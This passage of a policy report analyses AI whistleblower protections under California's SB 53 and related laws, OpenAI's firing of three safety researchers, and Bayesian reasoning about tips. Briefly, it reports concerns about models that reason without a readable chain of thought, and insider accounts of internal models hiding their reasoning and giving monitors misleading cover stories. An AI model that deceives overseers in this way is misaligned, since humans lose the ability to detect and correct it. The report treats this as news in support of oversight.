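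The law is less clear about who counts as a covered employee. The Labor Code defines a critical safety incident more broadly for this purpose than SB 53 does for company reports. Its definition includes the theft of model weights even if the only harm is a loss of property. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for that risk, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading could cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risk, and courts may have to decide which reading applies.

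In the meantime, companies have to decide which employees they consider covered, because they must notify those employees of their rights, for example through a workplace notice or once a year in writing. An employee who has acknowledged a written notice has good evidence that her employer considered her covered. Without a notice, an employee may wrongly conclude that she has no protection at all.

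### Why a false report is easier to disclose than a danger

Suppose tests show that a new model can effectively help someone make a biological weapon. If the company tells the state that the model stayed below its danger threshold, any employee who knows otherwise may report the false statement to any government agency. If the company describes the result accurately and releases the model anyway, it may have broken no law, in which case Section 1102.5 gives no protection and only covered employees can safely report the danger.

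Those employees also need reason to believe that the danger meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to LawAI, a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents or a cyberattack of any size that a human directed the model to carry out. The R-7 engineer only has to compare two dates, but these employees would have to estimate the casualties from an event that has never happened.

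Ganz and Koch object in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that this puts the burden on the wrong people. A developer has no duty to update its assessment when staff discover a new risk, and most incident reports are due only after someone has suffered harm. Until then, the state depends on a small group of employees who may lose their jobs for speaking up.

Some false statements also fall outside the act. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written about an earlier draft of SB 53, describes a hypothetical model that gives excellent guidance on building conventional explosives. Neither that draft nor the final act lists such explosives among the weapons it covers. A company that lied about a test revealing this ability would therefore break SB 53 only if it also misrepresented how it had followed its framework.

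A company's own promises affect how much its staff can report. In April 2025, *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) warned California's expert group against protecting reports of danger only when a company had violated its own policies, because companies would then have a reason to adopt weak ones. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees but partly recreates it for everyone else. Any employee may report a broken framework commitment as a violation, so a company that commits to little limits what most of its staff can safely disclose.

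### What "reasonable cause to believe" requires

Both sections use the "reasonable cause to believe" standard, which LawAI regards as friendly to whistleblowers. Neither section defines the phrase, but it requires some factual basis as well as an honest suspicion. The R-7 engineer has a deployment log, a test database and the sentence from the draft. That should be enough even if the company later proves that an outside firm tested the model in March. A colleague who had only heard a rumour about the launch would have a much weaker claim.

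Under SB 53, an employee who reports a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk. An employee who reports a missed filing deadline does not have to consider that definition. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the law requires more than a good-faith concern, because the whistleblower would have to show that a catastrophic risk is foreseeable and material. She is right that the definition is demanding, but reasonable cause is a lower standard than proof.

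If the company fires a covered employee after her report, she must first show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then meet a much higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. According to LawAI, the burden of proof shifts in the same way when any other employee reports a violation of SB 53.

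A covered employee can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while her case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the request would discourage her colleagues from using their rights, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Financial remedies are less certain. Section 1102.5 sets a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, paid to the employee. LawAI considers this far too small to deter a large developer, although damages from a lawsuit could be larger. Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay or compensatory damages.

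### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable internal process for anonymously reporting a violation of the act or a catastrophic danger. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken, so the process must let the company reply to anonymous employees. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them, the company has no duty to share it with that person, though the act does not expressly forbid doing so.

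An employee can learn from the monthly update whether the company has corrected a false claim before its next filing. If it hasn't, she can report the claim to the state. The quarterly briefing creates a dated record that senior managers knew about the allegation, which would weaken a good-faith defence if they later approved the same claim.

Some evidence suggests that insiders prefer to raise concerns inside the company first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission report, which found that about 75% of the people who received the agency's whistleblower awards in fiscal 2021 had first raised their concerns internally. Award recipients are unusually successful whistleblowers, so the figure may not hold for insiders in general.

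SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" process. LawAI worries that a company could put in charge of it either its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or an executive whom a report might accuse. The act also does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only a dozen people worked on a test, a detailed complaint about it may reveal who wrote it.

An employee may use the channel if she honestly believes that something is wrong, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone who properly uses the channel to report an honest hunch, and whose name then leaks, still has no claim under that section. Employees outside the covered group may not have access to the channel, although section 1102.5 should protect them if they use it to report a violation.

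### The split between two state offices

Companies send their incident reports and internal-use summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, but section 1107.1 lists the Attorney General, not that office, among the recipients of a covered employee's tip. An employee who suspects a violation can still write to the Office under section 1102.5, because the Office is a government agency. But section 1102.5 doesn't cover an employee who wants to warn the state about a danger that breaks no law, so she may not be protected if she writes to the Office.

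As a result, one office will often hold the filing while the other holds the tip that contradicts it. In AGORA's copy of the act, both offices may pass incident reports and covered employees' tips to other appropriate state agencies. The act has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries, and it is unclear whether an investigator from the Attorney General's office would meet the need-to-know rule for reading them. An employee who suspects a summary is false can reduce the problem by sending the same tip to both offices.

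An insider should not assume that either office will keep her name secret. SB 53 requires anonymity only for the company's internal channel. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, but any confidentiality there would have to come from the older law that created the hotline. Before passing a tip to another public body, the two offices must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the employee's identity, although the Attorney General's yearly summary of tips must protect it. SB 53 exempts tips from public records requests only if they come from covered employees. Other employees' tips are protected only by any exemptions already in the records law.

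### Contractors, outside evaluators and the press

Neither section covers contractors. Frontier companies use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so some of the people who know most about a test have little protection. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat her as an employee. Section 1102.5 also counts some "client employers" (roughly, businesses that use workers supplied by another firm) as employers, so it may help a tester whom a staffing agency places with a developer.

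Ganz and Koch consider independent evaluation organisations best placed to oversee models, because they do not share the developer's incentives. Yet a developer can use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluation firm from taking its concerns to a regulator or to the developer's own board. An employee of such a firm may have some protection from her own employer, because section 1102.5 does not specify that the violation must be her employer's, but that would not stop the developer from hiring a different firm next time.

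Neither section protects an employee who goes to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent. The public is not on either section's list of recipients, although Luskin describes SB 53 as protecting employees who warn the public. Neither section would therefore cover an essay like the one David Robinson published in The Atlantic.

SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and the term may not cover members of Congress. Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. It almost certainly means California's, because the act requires the Attorney General to report to the California legislature on the tips received. The US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway.

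### What an employee may hand over

Confidentiality agreements can discourage employees from reporting even when a court would refuse to enforce them. According to the Institute for Law & AI, in 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms or give up their vested equity. OpenAI later apologised and promised to drop the terms. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from using any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" to prevent a covered employee from making a protected report.

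Section 1102.5 mentions only rules, regulations and policies, as did an earlier draft of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI doubted that this wording would reach an individual agreement that did not result from a wider company policy. The final act also mentions contracts, which solved the problem for covered employees. Others who have signed such an agreement may need a court to find it contrary to public policy.

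Trade secrets raise a separate problem because they include much of what a frontier developer knows about its models. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity from civil and criminal liability to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity should cover an employee who sends the Attorney General confidential test results to prove that a filing is false, but it may not cover one who sends the same results to prove a danger that breaks no law.

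Section 1102.5 offers less protection because it does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets or lawyer-client communications. Read literally, an employer could fire an employee for giving the state a secret test method, even if the federal immunity protected her from liability for doing so. Section 1107.1 has no such exclusion, so it better protects the employees it covers.

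The safest tip therefore contains the facts that show the discrepancy and little else. The R-7 engineer can make her case with two dates, the sentence from the draft, and her message of 9 April. She does not need to send model weights, source code, or dangerous test questions. The company's legal advice requires particular care, because its lawyers often help decide whether to report an incident. An employee can generally report the date staff discovered the incident if she knows it first-hand, but the lawyers' memo about the incident is probably privileged. METR advises employees to consult a lawyer before making a disclosure inside or outside the company, and lists organisations that help them find one.

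### Europe's channel and its limits for Americans

The European AI Office accepts reports through an online whistleblower tool. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has also applied to the AI Act. METR describes the directive's protections as enforceable for employees whose contracts come under EU law. According to LawAI, the directive also covers whistleblowers' family members. SB 53 does not, although section 1102.5 bars an employer from retaliating against an employee because a relative reported a violation. Protection for relatives matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

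Companies that signed the Code of Practice have committed to promoting a healthy risk culture. One example of such a culture is protecting workers from retaliation if they report systemic risks to the authorities. The companies must also tell their workers about their whistleblower policy every year.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office if no American agency has enough expertise. This would be risky for an employee in California. Section 1102.5 covers violations of American law, so a false statement in a European model report is covered only if it also breaks a state or federal rule. The AI Office is not among the recipients listed in section 1107.1, and the federal trade-secret immunity applies to disclosures to American officials. The employee might have little to rely on beyond her employer's commitments under the Code, if it has signed.

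### New York, Illinois and the federal proposal

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will make certain false statements violations of state law. LawAI describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader than California's. The New York law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. Serious harm to a single person can qualify as such a danger.

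Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The law copies most of California's whistleblower section but largely removes the split between offices. Covered employees may report violations and catastrophic dangers to either office that receives incident reports, the state's emergency management agency or its Attorney General.

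The Illinois law also changes the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already lets any employee tell a government agency about a danger she believes in good faith to be substantial and specific. A new clause prohibits retaliation against an employee who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a violation of the AI law. METR notes that the clause does not name a recipient, so it may protect someone who goes to the press. Neither California section gives employees that protection. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* explains that the general act has excluded contractors since January 2025, so they do not benefit from the new clause.

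The Illinois General Assembly's text also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' tips "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers a different subject. A court would probably apply the exemption as intended, but until legislators correct the text, employees in Illinois can be slightly less certain that their tips won't become public.

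The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private-sector employees, only statutes for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety and food safety. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would add one for AI. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It would also void agreements that force disputes into private arbitration, which SB 53 allows. The bill's remedies include reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

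### The case for narrow protection

LawAI sees one advantage in letting only covered employees report dangers that break no law. These employees are responsible for handling critical safety incidents and are likely to be the best judges of a risk, so their reports should be better informed. An agency with few AI specialists would have trouble telling a sound warning about biological weapons from a mistaken one. The argument is much weaker for exposing a company's false compliance report, because the decisive evidence may be a deployment log or a tester's contract, and the employee who holds it may know nothing about biology.

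Companies also have legitimate secrets. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights or methods by hiring one employee who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

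These reasons justify controlling who receives the information, but not excluding so many of the people who have it from the law's protection. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office with procedures for handling, sharing and acting on what it receives. This would make leaks less likely and give employees more confidence that someone could use the information they had taken a risk to provide.

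Luskin calls SB 53's definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and expects years of litigation over them. She contrasts them with the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, which protects whistleblowers from retaliation without a monetary threshold. Her criticism applies most strongly to warnings about danger. SB 53's threshold is less of an obstacle to checking compliance reports, because any employee can report a violation of the law without estimating how many people might die.

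Excluding contractors and outside evaluators is harder to defend. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and the Institute for Law & AI called that scope close to ideal. A developer has already given its evaluators access to the model and the test results, so a confidential report from them to one secure office would expose its secrets to few additional people. When a company describes an outside test in its transparency report, the evaluators who ran it may be the only people outside the company who can tell whether the description is accurate.

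## Why employees speak or stay silent

The engineer who found the gap in R-7's testing may have a strong legal position and still decide to keep quiet. She has to weigh what a report might achieve against what it might cost her. In simplified form, she reports if

p × (V + R) + D > q × L + S

The left side shows the benefits, where p is the chance that someone acts on the employee's report, V is the value she places on getting the false statement corrected, and R is any reward. D is what she gains from speaking up even if nobody acts, such as a clear conscience. The right side shows the harms, where q is the chance that the company punishes her, L is what she would lose if it did, and S is what she would suffer even if it didn't, including stress, lawyers' fees and strained friendships.

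Few people would make this calculation, and nobody can measure conscience exactly. But it shows that moral motives can work in two ways. An engineer who mainly wants the report corrected (a high V) may stay silent if she expects the agency to ignore her, because a low p reduces the weight of V. An engineer who couldn't live with keeping quiet (a high D) may report anyway. Legal protection lowers q and L, but it doesn't give either engineer more reason to expect the agency to act.

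### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what motivated whistleblowers in 30 cases drawn at random from public lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent roughly 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports. Where the sources were unclear, the paper gives a range whose upper end counts every unclear case as a yes.

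| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Went first to an outside party | 50% |
| Went to an outside party by the end | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Damaged their career | 43–57% |
| Helped their career | 17–30% |

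Money explains few of these decisions. The researchers found that only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, might have been motivated solely by a reward. But only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show how many more people would come forward for money. Beri and Baker also cite a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though their lawsuits entitled them to a share of any money recovered. Half of them reported stress-related health problems.

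Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts of each case to limit this bias, but they could not eliminate it.

Doubt that anyone would act on a report discouraged these people about as often as fear of retaliation did (40–83% of cases, compared with 43–83%). Social pressures were present in 47–77%. Only two of the 30 hesitated because a report might harm their organisation. AI staff may hesitate more often for that reason, because some believe their company is more careful than its rivals and would not want to weaken it.

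The study's main flaw is that it contains only successful and well-known cases. Everyone in it spoke up, so it can't show what share of employees with moral objections report them, and the 87% figure is compatible with thousands of equally troubled colleagues who said nothing. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dramatic firing helps to make a case famous, or too low, because a whistleblower whose employer silenced her early would never reach the lists. The figure for anonymity is almost certainly too low, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous.

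Many whistleblowers first tell a manager, then go outside the company when nothing happens. This finding is more reliable, because research without the bias towards famous cases supports it too. A company that ignores an internal complaint therefore makes a tip to the government more likely.

### What a reward would be worth

SB 53 provides no reward for tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. If California did the same, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 for a violation that drew SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

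That is a modest sum for a researcher at a frontier company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure Beri and Baker cite to show what some whistleblowers might be giving up. Most employees have no such offer, but the reward can be too small for them as well. Suppose a researcher thinks she has a one in four chance of losing her job if she reports, which would cost her $1 million in pay and unvested shares (shares she receives only if she stays). Her expected loss is $250,000. If she thinks her tip has a one in five chance of producing the maximum penalty, even a 30% reward has an expected value of only $60,000. The penalty would have to be about $4.2 million for a 30% reward alone to cover her expected loss, or $12.5 million for a 10% reward.

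A one-in-five chance of an award may also be too high. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and made awards to 47 people. Most of those tips were of little use, so an engineer with a deployment log that contradicts a filing would have much better odds than the average tipster. Her reward would also grow if the company had repeated the false claim in four quarterly summaries and a court treated each as a separate violation.

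Some AI employees could already qualify for an SEC award. If a company's false statement about safety also misled its investors, and the SEC collected more than $1 million, the person who exposed the statement could claim a share of the money. This might apply to a false system card, which investors can read, but is much less likely to apply to a confidential summary for California's Office of Emergency Services, which investors never saw.

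### Should the state pay for tips?

The argument for paying whistleblowers is that employees are often better off financially if they stay silent. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found people more likely to report wrongdoing when they stood to gain. They also rely on an economic model in which the best reward rises with the company's gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting. Both could be very large in AI. They recommend paying a larger share of the penalty than the SEC does, unless AI penalties are high enough to make up the difference, but always less than the whole penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, collect the reward and split the profit.

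Critics often object that rewards attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm to compliance if the agency rejects them. If officials often punished innocent companies, those companies would have less reason to obey the law. But the agency needs enough staff to sort the tips, and the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people has struggled to keep up.

Payment could also weaken the moral motives that drive most whistleblowers. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) compared rewards, protection from retaliation, legal duties to report and penalties for staying silent in survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees. A reward added little when employees found the misconduct morally offensive, and could make them less willing to report it. Money could be decisive when the misconduct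 did not offend them. The participants were predicting their own behaviour and had no real job at stake, so the results are better evidence about how incentives compare than about how many people would report misconduct.

If the finding holds for AI, rewards would be most useful for violations that seem minor to employees. An engineer who learns that her company hid a dangerous result about biological weapons would probably be alarmed enough to report it without a reward, but if she notices that a test began two weeks late, she may see only a paperwork error that isn't worth a fight with her manager. Many discrepancies in compliance reports will seem just as minor.

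A legal duty to report might also make it easier for an employee to speak up, because she could tell her colleagues that she had no choice. SB 53 places no such duty on individual employees. But under such a duty, employees who feared punishment for silence might send the state every doubt they had.

Tying the reward to the penalty creates further problems. The reward grows as violations accumulate, which gives an employee a reason to delay reporting. An employee who reports a smaller developer's lie would get nothing, because SB 53 sets no fine for that. The reward may also tempt people to skip the company's internal channel, which could have fixed an honest mistake in a day. At California's current penalty levels, the state would probably do more good by covering legal fees and lost wages for employees who bring credible evidence, whether or not the state wins a penalty. That would reduce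 the loss employees fear most.

### OpenAI's exit terms and published policies

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms, described earlier, made it expensive for departing staff to criticise the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his equity so that he could do so. The New York Times valued that equity at about $1.7 million, more than five times the largest possible reward from a 30% share of SB 53's penalty.

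After OpenAI's non-disparagement terms became public in May 2024, the company released most former staff from them and said it would not cancel vested equity. Former employees then had much less to lose by speaking. The change made less difference to current employees, who still lose their unvested shares if the company fires them.

OpenAI also published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. When the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 requires companies to have internal channels for raising concerns, but it doesn't require them to publish the rules for those channels. When a policy is public, an employee can read it or take it to a lawyer without alerting anyone at work. If the company later punishes her for following the policy, she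 can also hold it to what it published.

A written policy is of limited use if staff can't tell how managers will apply it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute about this problem.

### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had all worked on ways to monitor advanced models. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and staff can read this record, called a chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour. The three worried that new designs would let models reason without leaving this record. In August, Balesni helped write a proposal that AI companies should agree to avoid such designs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. He discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

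Balesni also shared the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he removed company secrets first. As OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt, whom METR had brought in to help. They communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

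On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the researchers into simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

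The researchers say OpenAI gave them three different explanations. Korbak wrote, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that managers cited how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

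All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni wrote that the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests (Associated Press, 2026).

OpenAI denies this. In a statement on 9 October its research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, but did not say what it was. They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings.

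Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, and disappearing messages leave no proof of what someone shared. The three had criticised the company openly before it fired them, which counts somewhat against the view that it fired them simply for speaking out. Korbak had written, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that he was glad OpenAI allowed him to say he was unhappy with much of what it did. But OpenAI has given the public no specific example of misconduct, and by Korbak's account it gave him none either. Talking to METR was part of his job. The case also resembles that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

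The dismissals don't directly test SB 53's protections, because the dispute concerns contacts with outside researchers, who are not among the recipients listed in either section of California's Labor Code. The dispute still affects what other employees expect. An engineer considering a tip can't tell whether OpenAI punished careless handling of secrets or unwelcome opinions, and either gives her reason to be afraid. She has also learned that the company may ask to see her personal phone.

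Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang feared that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in the dispute, and their statements do not show how many employees share these fears. Their open letter asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody would have to guess the limits. That would help whichever side is right about the firings. For its work with METR, Anthropic has told staff to share information except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

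The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from outside evaluators. That has not happened so far. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has since promised "deep access" to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman, asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention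 the warnings when it replied to Casar's questions about the attack on 31 August.

That reply shows how an official can receive an answer without learning that staff had predicted the problem, although it was not a compliance report. It also shows why employees may give up on internal channels. If the account is accurate, two people raised a concern with executives who could fix it, and the executives put the schedule first.

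### Why insiders talk to journalists

The firings did not stop insiders from talking. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Researchers had found some of these models difficult or impossible to control in tests. The most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

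OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Some of these claims overlap with what the companies must tell California in their internal-use summaries. If a model deceived its developer, the company may also have to file an incident report. An employee who knew the dates and models involved could help the state check whether the filings mention them. The Axios article names no models and gives no dates for the tests, so an official could not use it to show that a particular report is false.

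Employees who go to a journalist are more likely to be seeking secrecy than legal protection, because California's whistleblower sections do not cover disclosures to the press. A reporter can promise not to name a source, and California's shield law prevents courts from holding her in contempt for keeping that promise. SB 53 gives no similar assurance to an employee who reports to the state. A company will also have trouble working out who said what when two dozen people describe the same worry, whereas a detailed tip from one person is easier to trace.

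Many employees are also willing to criticise the industry openly as a group. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. She guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. Signing a general appeal with more than a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting alone to the government that a named manager approved a false statement.

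The insiders in the Axios report may also want action that no state agency can take. SB 53 gives officials no general power to stop the training of a model that a company has accurately described as hard to control. Executives, legislators and voters could change that, and a news story reaches all of them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that politicians responded quickly. Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public criticism can work faster than legislation, partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys and leave.

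An employee who writes to the Attorney General may hear nothing for months, because SB 53 requires only companies to send monthly updates to employees who report concerns. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and the lawsuit may persuade some insiders that his office is willing to act.

However, insiders may not prefer journalists. Everyone can read an Axios story, but tips to an agency are confidential, so the state could have received dozens without the public knowing. The Attorney General's first yearly summary of covered employees' tips, due in 2027, should give a rough idea of how many the state receives. In the meantime, his office could offer some of what draws people to reporters by acknowledging each tip, stating in advance how it will protect tipsters' names, and letting colleagues submit a joint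 account through a lawyer.

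## What a tip shows, and what silence shows

Suppose the California Attorney General's office receives one tip about developer A's latest internal-use summary and none about developer B's. The tip could be mistaken, and the silence about B could mean either that its summary is accurate or that the employees who know it is false are afraid to say so. The office can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how much weight to give the tip and the silence.

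### The calculation

The rule needs three numbers. Nobody has measured any of them for AI companies, so every figure here is invented to illustrate the method.

- Before any tip arrives, 10% of compliance reports are materially false. This is the base rate, P(false).
- A materially false report draws at least one tip 30% of the time. This is P(tip | false), the probability of a tip if the report is false.
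- An accurate report draws a tip 2% of the time, because an employee is mistaken or malicious. This is P(tip | accurate).

The probability that a report is false, once a tip has arrived, is then

P(false | tip) = P(false) × P(tip | false) / [P(false) × P(tip | false) + P(accurate) × P(tip | accurate)]

= 0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 63%

For example, if 100 of 1,000 reports are false, 30 of those draw a tip, as do 18 of the 900 accurate ones. So 30 of the 48 reports with tips (63%) are false, compared with 70 of the 952 without tips (about 7%). A tip therefore raises the probability that a report is false from 10% to 63%, while silence lowers it only to about 7%.

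Now suppose that fear cuts the chance of a tip about a false report from 30% to 5%. Then 5 of the 100 false reports draw a tip, along with the same 18 accurate ones, so a report that draws a tip now has a 22% chance of being false. If there is no tip, the chance is just under 10%, almost the same as the starting estimate.

| Invented assumptions | Chance the report is false after a tip | Chance after silence |
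|---|---|---|
| 10% of reports false; tips on 30% of false and 2% of accurate reports | 63% | 7% |
| Fear cuts tips on false reports to 5% | 22% | 10% |
| Fear cuts both kinds of tip to a sixth | 63% | 10% |
| Insiders nearly always speak: tips on 90% of false reports | 83% | 1% |
| Mistakes are common: tips on 10% of accurate reports | 25% | 8% |
| Only 1% of reports are false | 13% | 0.7% |

Fear always makes silence less informative, but its effect on tips depends on which tips it deters. A tip is stronger evidence the more often false company reports draw tips compared with accurate ones. If fear deters well-founded and baseless tips in equal proportion, each tip that still arrives is as strong evidence as before. It could even be stronger, because an employee who is risking her job has good reason to check her facts.

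Silence should reassure officials only where insiders would probably have spoken if something were wrong. Philosophers who study conspiracy theories have reached a similar conclusion. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses Charles Pigden's term "defectibility": a conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. A long period without defections is a reason to doubt that a supposed conspiracy exists if it is highly defectible, but not if defectors would be ruined.

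By this standard, silence about a public system card can be evidence that the card is accurate. Suppose a company says it ran a test, dozens of employees would know if it hadn't, and staff trust the reporting channel. A year without a complaint is then fairly good evidence that the company ran the test. It is much weaker evidence that a confidential summary is accurate when only six people have read it, even if none of them is afraid to report a problem.

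Some employees also stay silent because they don't realise that what they know contradicts a filing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how governments could check one another's compliance with AI treaties, raises this problem too. Officials would learn more by asking an engineer when she launched a model than by waiting for her to complain, and her answer would be useful whether or not it matched the company's account.

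### Several witnesses

The chance of a tip should rise with the number of people who know that a report is false. If n people know, and each independently has a probability q of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The term (1 − q)^n is the chance that all n witnesses stay silent. Even if each witness has only a 5% chance of reporting (q = 5%), the chance of at least one tip is 23% with five witnesses and 92% with fifty.

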